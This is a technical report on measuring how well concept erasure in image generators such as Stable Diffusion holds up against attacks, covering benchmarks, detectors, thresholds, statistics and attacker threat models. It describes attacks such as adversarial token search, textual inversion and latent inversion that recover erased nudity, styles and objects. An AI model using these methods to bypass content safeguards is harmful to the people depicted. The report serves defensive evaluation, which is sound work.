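# Measuring the robustness of concept-erased image generators: benchmarks, attack budgets and fair comparison of defences

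## What concept erasure changes in an image generator, and what robustness means

Concept erasure, also called concept unlearning, edits a text-to-image model so that it stops producing one target concept, such as nudity, a painter's style, a particular person's face or a kind of object. This report calls the model the original model before the edit and the erased model afterwards. Developers want such edits because image generators train on huge collections of captioned pictures from the internet, which include a lot of material that nobody would have selected by hand.

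Other remedies work poorly once a model is public. Stable Diffusion, the openly released generator used in most of this research, came with a filter that blocks unsafe pictures, but anyone who runs the code can switch it off. Retraining on cleaned data takes a lot of compute and only partly works. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, put the compute for Stable Diffusion 2.0 at 150,000 GPU-hours. On 4,703 test prompts, a nudity detector still flagged 417 images from this retrained version, compared with 796 from version 1.4. Their own edit of version 1.4, which took 1,000 small training steps, reduced the count to 134.

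Those prompts came from a fixed list, though. Robustness concerns what happens when somebody works at getting the concept back.

### From prompt to picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced latent diffusion models, which work on a compressed version of an image rather than on its pixels. The model's autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a small grid of numbers called a latent, and a decoder, which turns a latent back into an image.

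To make a picture, the program first passes the prompt to a text encoder. This is usually the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into an embedding, a list of numbers for each token. The program then generates a starting latent of random noise. A denoising network (a U-Net in Stable Diffusion) takes in the noisy latent, the embedding and the number of the current step, and predicts the noise in the latent. The program removes part of that noise and feeds the cleaner latent back into the network, often for about 50 rounds. The decoder turns the final latent into the picture.

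The seed is the number that fixes the starting noise. With the same prompt, settings and seed, a model gives the same picture; changing only the seed gives a different one. The seed matters in testing because a prompt can fail to bring back an erased concept at one seed and succeed at another. In their study of artistic styles, Gandikota and colleagues used the same four seeds per prompt for every method, so that differences came from the edits rather than from different starting noise.

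Text enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. Each layer multiplies the text embedding by two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, to get a key and a value for every token. The partly denoised image supplies the queries, and the match between queries and keys determines how much each token's value contributes to each region of the image. The remaining layers, including self-attention, process the image and don't use the prompt directly. Most erasure methods edit either the cross-attention layers or the remaining layers.

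Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to minimise the denoising loss

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise that training adds to the latent of a real image, $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $c$ is the embedding of the caption, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of the noise. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over images, captions, steps and noise.

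When generating, most systems also use classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the pull of the prompt. The network runs twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, $\varnothing$, and the program exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)+\alpha\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)\bigr),\qquad \alpha>1 .$$

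### Erasure by negative guidance: ESD

Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, is the method behind the figure of 134 above, and several later defences build on its loss. Gandikota and colleagues wanted a model that produces an image $x$ less often the more strongly the original model associates it with the target concept $e$:

$$P_\theta(x)\propto \frac{P_{\theta_0}(x)}{P_{\theta_0}(e\mid x)^{\eta}} .$$

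The weights $\theta_0$ belong to the original model, $\theta$ to the erased one, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Bayes' rule, together with the link between noise predictions and gradients of log-probability, turns this wish into a training loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{ESD}}=\mathbb{E}\,\Bigl\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,e,t)-\Bigl(\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing,t)-\eta\,\bigl(\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,e,t)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing,t)\bigr)\Bigr)\Bigr\rVert_2^2 .$$

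The term $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,e,t)$ is the prediction of the model being edited when the prompt names the concept. Everything inside the large brackets is the target for that prediction, and it comes from a frozen copy of the original model. The copy runs once with an empty prompt and once with the concept's name. The difference between the two outputs is the direction in which the name pushes the picture, and the minus sign reverses it. In effect, the target is the guidance formula with $-\eta$ in place of $\alpha$, so training builds a push away from the concept into the weights. Training needs no pictures of the concept, because the model being edited generates its own partly denoised images from the name.

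The choice of which layers to train matters as much as the loss function. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, which largely confines the change to prompts that mention the concept, so it suits concepts such as a named artist. ESD-u trains all the other layers of the U-Net and suits concepts such as nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't explicitly ask for them. Raising the erasure strength $\eta$ from 1 to 10 in ESD-u increased the share of nudity erased from 83% to 92%, but the drop in recognition accuracy on images of ordinary objects also grew from 7% to 34%.

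The only text in the loss is $e$. Gandikota and colleagues found that erasure often spreads to synonyms and related prompts, but the loss does not require it to spread to every input that used to produce the same pictures.

### Other places to intervene

Closed-form edits skip the training loop. In Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023, *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*) alter only the matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$ in the cross-attention layers. For each matrix they solve

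$$\min_W \sum_{i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-W_{\mathrm{old}}c_i^{*}\rVert_2^2+\sum_{j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W_{\mathrm{old}}c_j\rVert_2^2 .$$

The first sum makes each concept $c_i$ on the erase list $E$ behave like a harmless substitute $c_i^{*}$, such as "art" for an artist's name or the empty prompt for nudity. The second keeps the concepts on a preserve list $P$ as they were. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, and the edit takes less than a minute.

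Adversarially trained defences alternate between searching for a prompt that brings the concept back from the current weights and changing the weights so that this prompt fails too. The defences differ in where they make the change. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, classify RACE as retraining the U-Net, Receler as using adapters (small modules added to the network), and AdvUnlearn as retraining the text encoder. Receler and AdvUnlearn both start from ESD, according to *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025).

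Inference-time defences leave the model's weights unchanged and act during image generation. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) adds a safety term to the guidance formula, which steers each step away from unwanted content. TraSCE also steers the denoising steps and, like SLD, needs no training. Strictly speaking, these methods erase nothing, but researchers test them alongside weight edits, and "erased model" usually covers both. As with the filter, anyone who has a copy of the code can remove them.

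### Suppression, robustness and removal

Gandikota and colleagues claimed in 2023 that ESD "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights." This claim could mean several things, each of which needs different evidence.

In its weakest sense, erasure means suppression, where ordinary prompts, including those that name the concept, no longer produce it. Robustness is the stronger claim that someone with stated access and resources who tries to recover the concept will fail. Removal is a claim about the weights rather than prompts, and means that the erased model no longer contains what it needs to generate the concept at all.

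Suppose a developer erases "dog" by changing only how the cross-attention layers respond to that word. The prompt "a photo of a dog" now produces an empty lawn every time, so suppression holds. The layers that shape fur and muzzles are unchanged. An attacker searches for another string of tokens that pushes the latent in the old direction, finds one, and gets a dog, so robustness has failed. Removal has failed too, because the attacker changed no weights and the string contains no picture of a dog, so the model must still have been able to generate one.

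Measurements on Stable Diffusion 1.4 follow this pattern. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) used several methods to erase ten kinds of object and three art styles, then used a classifier to check for the erased concept in the output. They tried plain prompts, then UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that uses the erased model's weights to search for adversarial tokens, and then textual inversion, which searches directly for a new embedding that need not correspond to any real word. The table gives the average share of images in which the classifier found the concept.

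| Method | Plain prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk | Textual inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 21.0% | 65.9% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% |

All five methods appear to succeed on plain prompts. RECE, a closed-form method that repeatedly finds and edits away embeddings that still regenerate the concept, is the most instructive of the five. It holds up well against the token search but badly against textual inversion, so its robustness can only be judged relative to a specific attack.

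These numbers are weaker evidence about whether a concept was removed than the dog example suggests. Researchers also use textual inversion to teach a frozen generator new subjects from a handful of pictures, so an optimised embedding may add some of the content it seems to recover. The STEREO row is evidence against that explanation, because the same attack recovers little from this model, which combines adversarial prompt search with fine-tuning. But STEREO also did more damage to unrelated concepts, which the classifier recognised in 52.8% of its images, compared with 75.0% for UCE. Part of STEREO's resistance may therefore come from general damage to the model.

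A failed attack does not prove that a concept has been removed. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026) point out in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that a low success rate shows only that one search found nothing, and there may still be something to find. Lu and colleagues distinguish models that are guided away from a concept from models that have lost the ability to produce it. Some models that withstood their prompt attacks still completed the concept from a half-finished image.

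### The basic measures

The standard measure of robustness is the attack success rate, or ASR, the share of test cases in which an attack makes the erased model show the target concept. Mansi and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{p\in A}D\bigl(f_\theta(p)\bigr),$$

where $A$ is the set of adversarial prompts, $f_\theta(p)$ is the image that the erased model makes from prompt $p$, and $D$ is the detector, a classifier that returns 1 if it finds the concept and 0 otherwise. A lower ASR is better for the defender. The formula leaves out the seed for simplicity, although the outcome of any single case depends on it.

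Utility is how well the erased model still produces everything other than the target concept. It is measured separately from ASR because a generator that produced only grey squares would have an ASR of zero.

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares a collection of generated images with a collection of real ones. An image-recognition network called Inception turns every image into a list of features, and the score measures how far apart the two clouds of features lie, using their means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$:

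$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\bigr).$$

The subscripts $r$ and $g$ stand for real and generated, and a lower value is better. The CLIP score is the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of an image and of the prompt, so a higher score means that the image fits the prompt better. A high CLIP score on unrelated prompts indicates good utility. Some researchers also compute the score against the name of the target concept, where the goal is a low score.

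Neither score can be compared reliably between papers. Gandikota and colleagues report an FID of 14.50 for unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, while Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, report 16.7 for the same model. The useful comparison is between an erased model and its original under one set-up. Even then, the erased model can unexpectedly score better: ESD-u with nudity erased scored 13.68. Gandikota and colleagues suggest this is because the reference photographs, from the standard captioned collection COCO, contain no nudity.

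### Which generators the tests use

Much of the literature uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the closely related 1.5. Work from 2026 adds newer and larger generators, including SDXL, which is also a latent diffusion model, and Flux, a flow-matching model. The U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.4 predicts noise, whereas the network in a flow-matching model predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which the latent should move from noise towards an image.

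That change breaks some defences. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) reports that ESD in its original form is incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, a flow-matching model. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes an ESD loss rewritten for velocities, with an extra term that reduces the network's attention to the tokens naming the concept. UCE can be applied to any generator with linear cross-attention projections, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), whereas MACE, which combines closed-form edits with small trained modules for each concept, does not transfer to autoregressive generators, which build an image piece by piece instead of denoising it. A score for "ESD" on a flow-matching model therefore measures an adapted method on a different kind of network, and results from Stable Diffusion 1.4 predict it poorly.

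## Test prompts, detectors and how a success is counted

To measure an attack success rate, researchers choose a set of prompts, generate images from them, run a detector on each image, apply a threshold to its score and divide the number of successes by a total. Each step involves a choice, and these choices can change the rate substantially even when the erased model and the attack stay the same.

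### What the test prompts contain

I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts) is the usual starting point for unsafe content. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues released it in 2023 together with the SLD defence. They searched Lexica, a website that stores generated images with the prompts behind them, for 26 words and phrases associated with unsafe material. They collected the first 250 prompts for each term and removed duplicates, which left 4,703 prompts with an average length of 20 tokens. Real users wrote these prompts, and few of them are openly offensive. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, scored their toxicity from 0 to 1 and found that only 1.5% reached 0.5. (NSFW stands for "not safe for work".)

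A prompt found with an unsafe search term doesn't necessarily produce an unsafe picture. Chen and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate images from I2P and three smaller prompt sets. Three annotators labelled each image for nudity, violence and horror, and the majority decided each label. The 4chan set contains sentences from that message board. The Lexica set comes from the same website as I2P but uses 34 different search terms. The Template set inserts each of 30 unsafe phrases into the same sentence.

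| Set | Prompts | Images per prompt | Nudity | Violence | Horror | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 4,703 | 1 | 15.5% | 10.1% | 20.7% | 41.0% |
| 4chan | 500 | 3 | 15.0% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 23.1% |
| Lexica | 404 | 3 | 13.8% | 10.1% | 39.0% | 54.4% |
| Template | 30 | 20 | 27.3% | 33.2% | 34.3% | 75.8% |

The original model shows nudity on only about 15.5% of I2P prompts. This would be the success rate on the full list with no defence, so a rate of 5% would mean that roughly a third of the nudity had survived. The wording of a prompt is a poor guide to what it will produce. Every 4chan prompt is highly toxic, yet this set has the smallest share of unsafe images, probably because many of the prompts are opinions that describe nothing visual.

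Researchers who attack nudity erasure usually cut I2P down to prompts on which the original model shows nudity, which removes cases that could never count as a success. One common subset has 142 prompts. A detector selects the prompts, so the test leaves out those whose nude images it tends to miss. The selection also depends on the seed, so with other seeds even the original model can score below 100% on the subset.

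I2P leaves out artistic styles, objects, fictional characters and named people, and other benchmarks fill these gaps. UnlearnCanvas contains images of the same kinds of object in many artistic styles, so a tester can check whether erasing one style also damages the objects or the other styles. Six-CD covers harmful content, nudity, celebrities, copyrighted characters, objects and art styles. The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark, by Moon, Lee and colleagues (2025), tests 33 concepts drawn from celebrities, styles, intellectual property and unsafe content. Its robustness tests include attack prompts and ordinary prompts in other languages. No method did best on all of the benchmark's criteria. M-ErasureBench adds inputs other than text, and the SEE benchmark focuses on side effects.

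Even for a single concept, the choice of prompts can decide whether erasure appears to succeed. In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) erased the video-game character Mario and tested the result with 1,000 images at five levels of prompt complexity. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, rated how closely each image resembled Mario, and they converted the ratings to percentages. After erasure with UCE, the average score was 9.6% for prompts that contained little more than his name, 1.3% for prompts that also gave him something to do, and 77.3% for prompts that described him without naming him.

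Pham and colleagues mainly propose Diversified Unlearning, an addition to existing methods that erases a concept using a set of varied prompts instead of a single keyword. Averaged over the five levels, ESD scored 13.5 with this addition and 16.3 without it (lower is better). On descriptive prompts that leave out the name, it scored 59.1 with the addition and 48.5 without it. Testing only with descriptions would therefore reverse the ranking given by the average.

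### Detectors and human judgement

NudeNet, the standard detector for nudity, detects exposed body parts in an image and gives each one a confidence score between 0 and 1. Its categories include breasts, buttocks and genitals, but also armpits, bellies and feet, so the tester has to decide which count as nudity.

The choice of which body parts to count changes how two versions of UCE compare in Pham and colleagues' I2P results. NudeNet found 743 exposed body parts in the original model's images, of which 381 were armpits, bellies or feet. UCE reduced the total to 253, and UCE with the diversified prompts reduced it to 196. The entire difference between the two versions came from armpits, bellies and feet, which fell from 153 to 96. The number of breasts, buttocks and genitals was 100 for both, and detections of female breasts rose from 56 to 62. Chen and colleagues separate the two groups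 with the Genital Ratio Difference, which subtracts the share of other body parts erased from the share of intimate ones erased. SalUn, a method that retrains the weights most sensitive to the concept, scored −6.4%, meaning that it removed parts such as feet and armpits at a higher rate than the parts it was meant to remove.

Few studies check their detector against people. Chen and colleagues did, using their human labels for 8,015 images. They compared four detectors:

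- NudeNet, which covers only nudity.
- CLIP, used to pick the best match among the three unsafe themes and a neutral description.
- MHSC, a set of small classifiers trained on top of CLIP's image encoder.
- A visual question-answering model (VQA), which answers whether the image shows a given theme. An image counts as unsafe if the probability of "yes" is above 0.5.

NudeNet's accuracy on nudity was 81.8%, but accuracy can be misleading when most images don't contain the concept. MHSC was 73.6% accurate on horror but found only 16.0% of the images that people had labelled as horror. CLIP found 35.0% of the violent images. Relying on either detector for these concepts would make almost any defence look strong. The VQA model found 94.8% of the horror images, and Chen and colleagues chose it for their benchmark. It produces more false alarms than misses. Its F1 score of 83.8%, which combines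 both kinds of error, implies that about a quarter of the images it flagged as horror were not horror according to the annotators.

The effect of such errors on a success rate is easy to calculate. If a detector finds a share $s$ of the images that truly show the concept, and wrongly flags a share $f$ of those that don't, then a true success rate $r$ appears as

$$r_{\mathrm{observed}}=s\,r+f\,(1-r).$$

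With $s=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, a defence that an attacker breaks in 20% of cases has a measured success rate of 26%, and one that the attacker breaks in 2% of cases has a measured rate of 11.6%. The tenfold difference between the defences shrinks to just over twofold because most of the second figure consists of false alarms. Solving the formula for $r$ corrects the estimate, but only if $s$ and $f$ are known for the images in question. Chen and colleagues labelled images from an unedited model, and a detector may behave differently on the distorted or half-formed pictures that erased models often produce under attack.

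Differences between detectors probably explain some of the disagreement in the literature. On the 4,703 I2P prompts, Gandikota and colleagues counted an 83% drop in nudity for ESD-u with NudeNet. Chen and colleagues tested the same method on the same prompts, at the same erasure strength, and measured a 72% drop with the VQA model. The seeds and other generation settings also differed, so the detector may not explain the whole gap.

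Most studies detect objects with an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photos sorted into categories. The classifier ranks all its categories for each picture, and the tester decides whether the erased object must rank first or only in the top five to count as present. Pham and colleagues report both versions for a ResNet-50 classifier, as the share of images in which the object is absent. For cassette players, the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 already scores 88% by the top-one rule, but 6.8% by the top-five rule. The model can clearly draw cassette players, but the classifier tends to rank another category first, perhaps a similar piece of audio equipment. UCE scores 100% by the top-one rule and 99.2% by the top-five rule, so its apparent effect is 12 percentage points by the first rule and 92 by the second. Readers need the original model's score to see that most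 of UCE's top-one score is not due to erasure.

The choice between the top-one and top-five rules can also reverse a ranking. Pham and colleagues erased five objects at once with AP, a fine-tuning method, and then attacked the model by adding noise during generation. The diversified version of AP resisted slightly better than the original under the top-one rule (81.2% of images lacked the object, against 79.6%) but slightly worse under the top-five rule (62.0% against 64.8%).

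Styles are harder to judge, because there is often no agreed point at which a picture stops being in an artist's style. Many researchers use similarity scores instead, but these can disagree. When Pham and colleagues erased the style of the illustrator Kelly McKernan, plain ESD did better than the diversified version on CLIP score, while the diversified version did better on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, by 0.65 to 0.64. They also point out that CLIP can give the better erasure a worse score. A picture that loses the style but keeps the fox from the prompt may match the prompt better than one that keeps some of the style but loses the fox. A classifier trained on labelled examples of styles, such as those in UnlearnCanvas, avoids this problem, but it can recognise only the styles in its training set.

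Vision-language judges are more flexible, since the tester can describe the concept in words or supply a reference picture. For celebrities, Pham and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-72B a photograph of the person and the generated image, and asked it for a score from 0 to 4. A score of 1 meant the picture was almost certainly not of the same person, 3 meant it appeared to show the person even if the face was partly distorted, and 4 meant an unmistakable match. They averaged the scores and converted them to percentages.

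The result is an average score, not a success rate. An average of 25% can mean that a quarter of the pictures are perfect likenesses, or that every picture scored 1 and none of them shows the person. Pham and colleagues call these averages recovery rates, and under the noise attack they report 39.6% for AP and 14.9% for its diversified version. Diversification clearly helped, but these figures do not give the number of recognisable celebrities. To count those, a tester would have to set a threshold, such as a score of 3 or more.

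### How a threshold can change a ranking

NudeNet's confidence scores need a threshold too. Pham and colleagues report the same attack at four thresholds. They tested several methods for erasing nudity, including AGE, which fine-tunes a model so that its noise prediction for the target concept matches its prediction for a carefully chosen substitute. The adversarial prompts came from Ring-A-Bell, a black-box attack that prepares its prompts without using the erased model's weights. The table gives the success rates on one of three sets of attack prompts. The percentages are consistent with a set of 95 images, so the equivalent number of images is in brackets.

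| NudeNet threshold | AGE | Diversified-AGE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 35.8% (34) | 51.6% (49) |
| 0.5 | 32.6% (31) | 40.0% (38) |
| 0.7 | 17.9% (17) | 16.8% (16) |
| 0.8 | 5.3% (5) | 4.2% (4) |

At thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, the diversified version is worse than the method it is meant to improve, but at 0.7 and 0.8 it is slightly better. The other two prompt sets show a similar pattern, although the methods tie at 0.7 on one of them. The images are the same in every row of the table. Raising the threshold can only remove successes, but it removes them faster for one model than for the other.

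Pham and colleagues describe this as better performance under stricter criteria. That is fair for the highest thresholds, but the evidence there is much weaker. Diversified-AGE leads by only one image at 0.8, whereas it trails by 15 at 0.3. A high threshold also favours the defender, because it counts only images that the detector scores with high confidence. NudeNet's confidence score is for the presence of a body part, and it may depend on blur, size or drawing style as well as on how explicit the picture is. Diversified-AGE may let through more partial or ambiguous nudity and slightly less unmistakable nudity. Looking at the images would settle this.

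The threshold also changes how serious the problem appears. On the same 95 pictures, plain UCE fails in 49.5% of cases at a threshold of 0.3 and in 4.2% at 0.8. A paper could therefore report that half of the attacks succeed or call UCE robust, depending on which threshold it used.

Researchers could remove most of this ambiguity by publishing the success rate at a range of thresholds and choosing the main threshold before the comparison. The range would show readers whether the ranking of two methods depends on the threshold. The main threshold should preferably be checked against human labels on images from erased models. If researchers choose it after seeing the results, they can pick one that favours the method they prefer.

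### What the successes are divided by

Suppose, as an invented example, that a tester starts with 200 prompts. The original model shows the target concept on 150 of them. The erased model shows it on 30 of those 150 without any attack. The tester then attacks the remaining 120 prompts and brings the concept back on 36. Each of the following is a defensible way to report the result:

| Successes counted | Divided by | Result |
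|---|---|---|
| New successes (36) | All prompts (200) | 18% |
| New successes (36) | Prompts that the original model shows and the erased model blocks (120) | 30% |
| All successes (66) | All prompts (200) | 33% |
| All successes (66) | Prompts that the original model shows (150) | 44% |

The 30% figure isolates the effect of the attack, since it leaves out prompts that needed no attack and prompts that never produced the concept. But each defence then has its own denominator. A weak defence that fails on the easy prompts without an attack will face the attack only on the harder ones, so its score can look better than that of a stronger defence. The 44% figure avoids this because it uses the same 150 prompts for every defence, and it measures how often an attacker ends up with the concept. But it doesn't show how much of the result is due to the attack, so it should appear next to the success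 rate without an attack, here 20% (30 of 150).

In the tests by Lu and colleagues, RECE scored 4.0% on plain prompts and 7.2% under UnlearnDiffAtk, so the attack added only a little. Without the plain-prompt figure, the 7.2% could have come entirely from the attack or not at all from it.

Chen and colleagues use a different ratio again, the Erasure Proportion:

$$\mathrm{EP}=\frac{N_{\mathrm{original}}-N}{N_{\mathrm{original}}} .$$

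$N_{\mathrm{original}}$ is the number of images from the original model in which the detector finds the concept, and $N$ is the number after erasure. A higher value is better, unlike with ASR. The formula compares totals rather than individual prompts, so if erasure removes nudity from 50 images and introduces it into 20 others, the formula counts only the net drop of 30. The value is negative if the detector flags more images after erasure than before. This happened on the 4chan prompts when Chen and colleagues used ESD-x to erase nudity, violence and horror together, which gave a value of −5.4%.

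Readers also cannot convert an Erasure Proportion into a success rate without knowing $N_{\mathrm{original}}$. A value of 94% means that 6% of the original successes remain. The success rate is then 5.4% if the original model showed the concept in 90% of the test images, and 3% if it showed the concept in half of them.

Chen and colleagues applied this measure to 13 methods, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4. To test robustness on nudity, they used Ring-A-Bell to prepare 150 prompts and generated ten images from each. The table compares their results for these attack prompts with those for the ordinary I2P prompts. The "negative prompt" row refers to a built-in option of Stable Diffusion that steers each denoising step away from a word the user supplies.

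| Method | Nudity erased, I2P prompts | Nudity erased, Ring-A-Bell prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | 83% | 6% |
| SLD, medium setting | 67% | 3% |
| SLD, maximum setting | 97% | 94% |
| ESD-x | 42% | 11% |
| ESD-u | 64% | 44% |
| UCE | 65% | 49% |
| SalUn | 81% | 74% |
| MACE | 65% | 92% |
| AdvUnlearn | 72% | 92% |

A method's rank on ordinary prompts is a poor guide to its rank under attack. Negative prompting falls from third of the 13 methods to tenth, while AdvUnlearn and MACE rise from the middle on I2P to near the top. Chen and colleagues attribute AdvUnlearn's strength to its adversarial training. They suggest that MACE does well because it learns from unsafe images, which changes how it handles the picture as well as how it responds to words.

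They also describe AdvUnlearn as the most robust method overall, although SLD at its maximum setting scores higher across nudity, violence and horror (96.1% against 94.0%). Their recommendation of AdvUnlearn doesn't follow from these scores, but it still makes sense for models with public weights, because anyone who runs the code can switch SLD off.

The two columns have different denominators because they use different prompts, and the original model responds differently to each set. The rise for AdvUnlearn and MACE is therefore not evidence that an attack makes them safer. The Ring-A-Bell prompts probably produce more explicit pictures than the I2P prompts, for which many of the detections may be borderline. It is safe to compare methods within a column, since they all faced the same prompts, detector and denominator, but risky to compare scores across a row. Ring-A-Bell also uses one fixed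 list of prompts against all the methods, so a high score in the right-hand column shows resistance to that list, and an attack that adapts to each model could do better.

### How much of a difference is chance

Even with the prompts, detector, threshold and denominator settled, a success rate is an estimate from a limited number of cases. A different sample of similar prompts would give a somewhat different figure. This uncertainty is usually expressed as a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples.

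The simplest textbook interval works badly for small samples and for rates near zero, which are common in this field. For one success in 50 attempts, it runs from −1.9% to 5.9%. The Wilson interval avoids impossible values. With $n$ cases, an observed rate $\hat p$ and $z=1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}} .$$

If 30 of 142 prompts succeed, the observed rate is 21.1%. The term $z^2/2n$ is 0.0135 and the denominator is 1.027, so the interval is centred at 21.9%. The part after the ± sign is 6.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 15% to 29%. A paper that reports "21.13%" therefore gives two decimal places for a rate that is uncertain by several percentage points.

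For one success in 50 attempts, the interval is about 0.4% to 10.5%, so the test is too small to distinguish a defence that fails once in 250 attempts from one that fails once in ten. Zero successes don't prove perfect robustness either. In the Ring-A-Bell test by Pham and colleagues, the attack never succeeded against the strongest method, a fine-tuning method called ACE, at a threshold of 0.5 on the prompt set in the table above. If that set has 95 images, the upper end of the interval is still 3.9%.

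These calculations assume that the cases are independent, but images from the same prompt are not. The Template set has 600 images from only 30 prompts, and a prompt that gets past a defence at one seed will probably do so at others. If the correlation between images from the same prompt were 0.5, the 600 images would carry about as much information as 57 independent ones. Generating more images per prompt improves the estimate for those 30 prompts but gives little information about how the defence would handle other prompts.

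The interval also accounts only for chance in which cases were chosen. It leaves out detector errors and the possibility that a stronger attack would have succeeded more often. A test with 10,000 prompts and a weak attack would give a very narrow interval around a success rate that is much too low.

### Comparing two defences on the same prompts

Suppose that an attack breaks defence A on 30 of 142 prompts and defence B on 20. The Wilson intervals are 15% to 29% for A and 9% to 21% for B. Their overlap does not mean that the test found no real difference, because the intervals treat the two results as if they came from separate groups of prompts. Both defences faced the same prompts, so a paired comparison can account for some prompts being easier to exploit than others.

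McNemar's test compares defences A and B using only the prompts on which exactly one of them fails, because prompts on which both fail or both hold don't help to separate them. If A and B were equally robust, A would be as likely as B to be the one that fails on each of these prompts. The test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be in that case.

If all 20 prompts that break B also break A, the defences differ on ten prompts, all of which break only A. A split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.002 if the defences were equally good, which is strong evidence that B is better. If only five prompts break both, the defences differ on 40 prompts, of which 25 break only A and 15 break only B. The probability of a split at least this uneven is then about 0.15, so the result could easily be chance. The success rates are 21% and 14% in both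 cases, so the results for individual prompts are needed to tell them apart.

Published tables rarely include those results. At a threshold of 0.3, attacks succeeded on 34 prompts for AGE and 49 for its diversified version, apparently out of 95. If every prompt that broke AGE also broke the diversified version, the p-value would be below 0.001. If no prompt broke both, it would be about 0.12. The table is compatible with either case, so it can't show whether the diversified version is really worse at that threshold. At 0.8, the counts were five and four, which wouldn't be evidence of a difference however the prompts overlapped.

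A paired comparison needs the same prompts, seeds, detector and threshold for both defences, and one recorded outcome per prompt for each. If a test uses several images per prompt, the analysis has to resample or compare whole prompts, because treating every image as a separate pair would overstate the evidence. None of this requires more computing time, since researchers already have a result for each prompt when they calculate the success rate. They could publish these results in a small file alongside the rate.

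## What the attacker is assumed to know and control

Two defences tested with the same prompts, seeds and detector can still have incomparable success rates, because one attacker could read the model's weights and the other could only type prompts. Researchers usually record this difference by calling an attack white-box if it uses the erased model's weights or gradients and black-box if it does not. That label doesn't cover what other resources the attacker has or which inputs the attacker may alter, so a usable threat model has to specify all three separately.

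The attacker may have the erased model's weights, know only its architecture, or see only the images it generates. Knowledge of the defence is a separate assumption, because someone can download the weights without knowing how the developer edited them, or read about the editing method without having the weights.

It can also help the attacker to have the original model, pictures of the target concept, a copy of the text encoder or a classifier that recognises the concept. Testers should take particular care to report any classifier, because an attack that optimises against the same classifier used to count successes may find pictures that fool it without showing the concept.

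Nearly every attacker can change the prompt. Some can also supply an embedding, choose the starting latent, alter the sampler (the procedure that removes the noise step by step) or retrain the weights. Control of the seed also matters. *To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) introduced the white-box attack UnlearnDiffAtk and kept each test prompt's original seed and guidance scale. A hosted service may pick a new seed for every picture, so a prompt that works in their test could fail on such a service.

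Calling an attacker "white-box" or "black-box" doesn't fully describe the threat, because success also depends on which inputs the attacker controls. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) used ten kinds of object as target concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted how often a detector found the erased object. Against Receler, an adversarially trained defence, a learned embedding brought the object back in 56.0% of images when the attacker had trained it on the erased model (white-box), and in 12.4% when the attacker had trained it on the original (black-box). A black-box attacker with no access to the erased weights did better than both, at 79.0%, by supplying an empty prompt and a starting latent recovered from a picture of the object.

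As with textual inversion, part of that 79.0% may come from content the attacker supplied, which is another reason to record what the attacker has.

### Where the common attacks fall

The table applies the three questions to seven attacks. *Prompting4Debugging* (Chin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents P4D, and *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) presents Ring-A-Bell. MMA-Diffusion prepares its inputs with a surrogate model that stands in for the target. Concept inversion applies textual inversion to an erased model.

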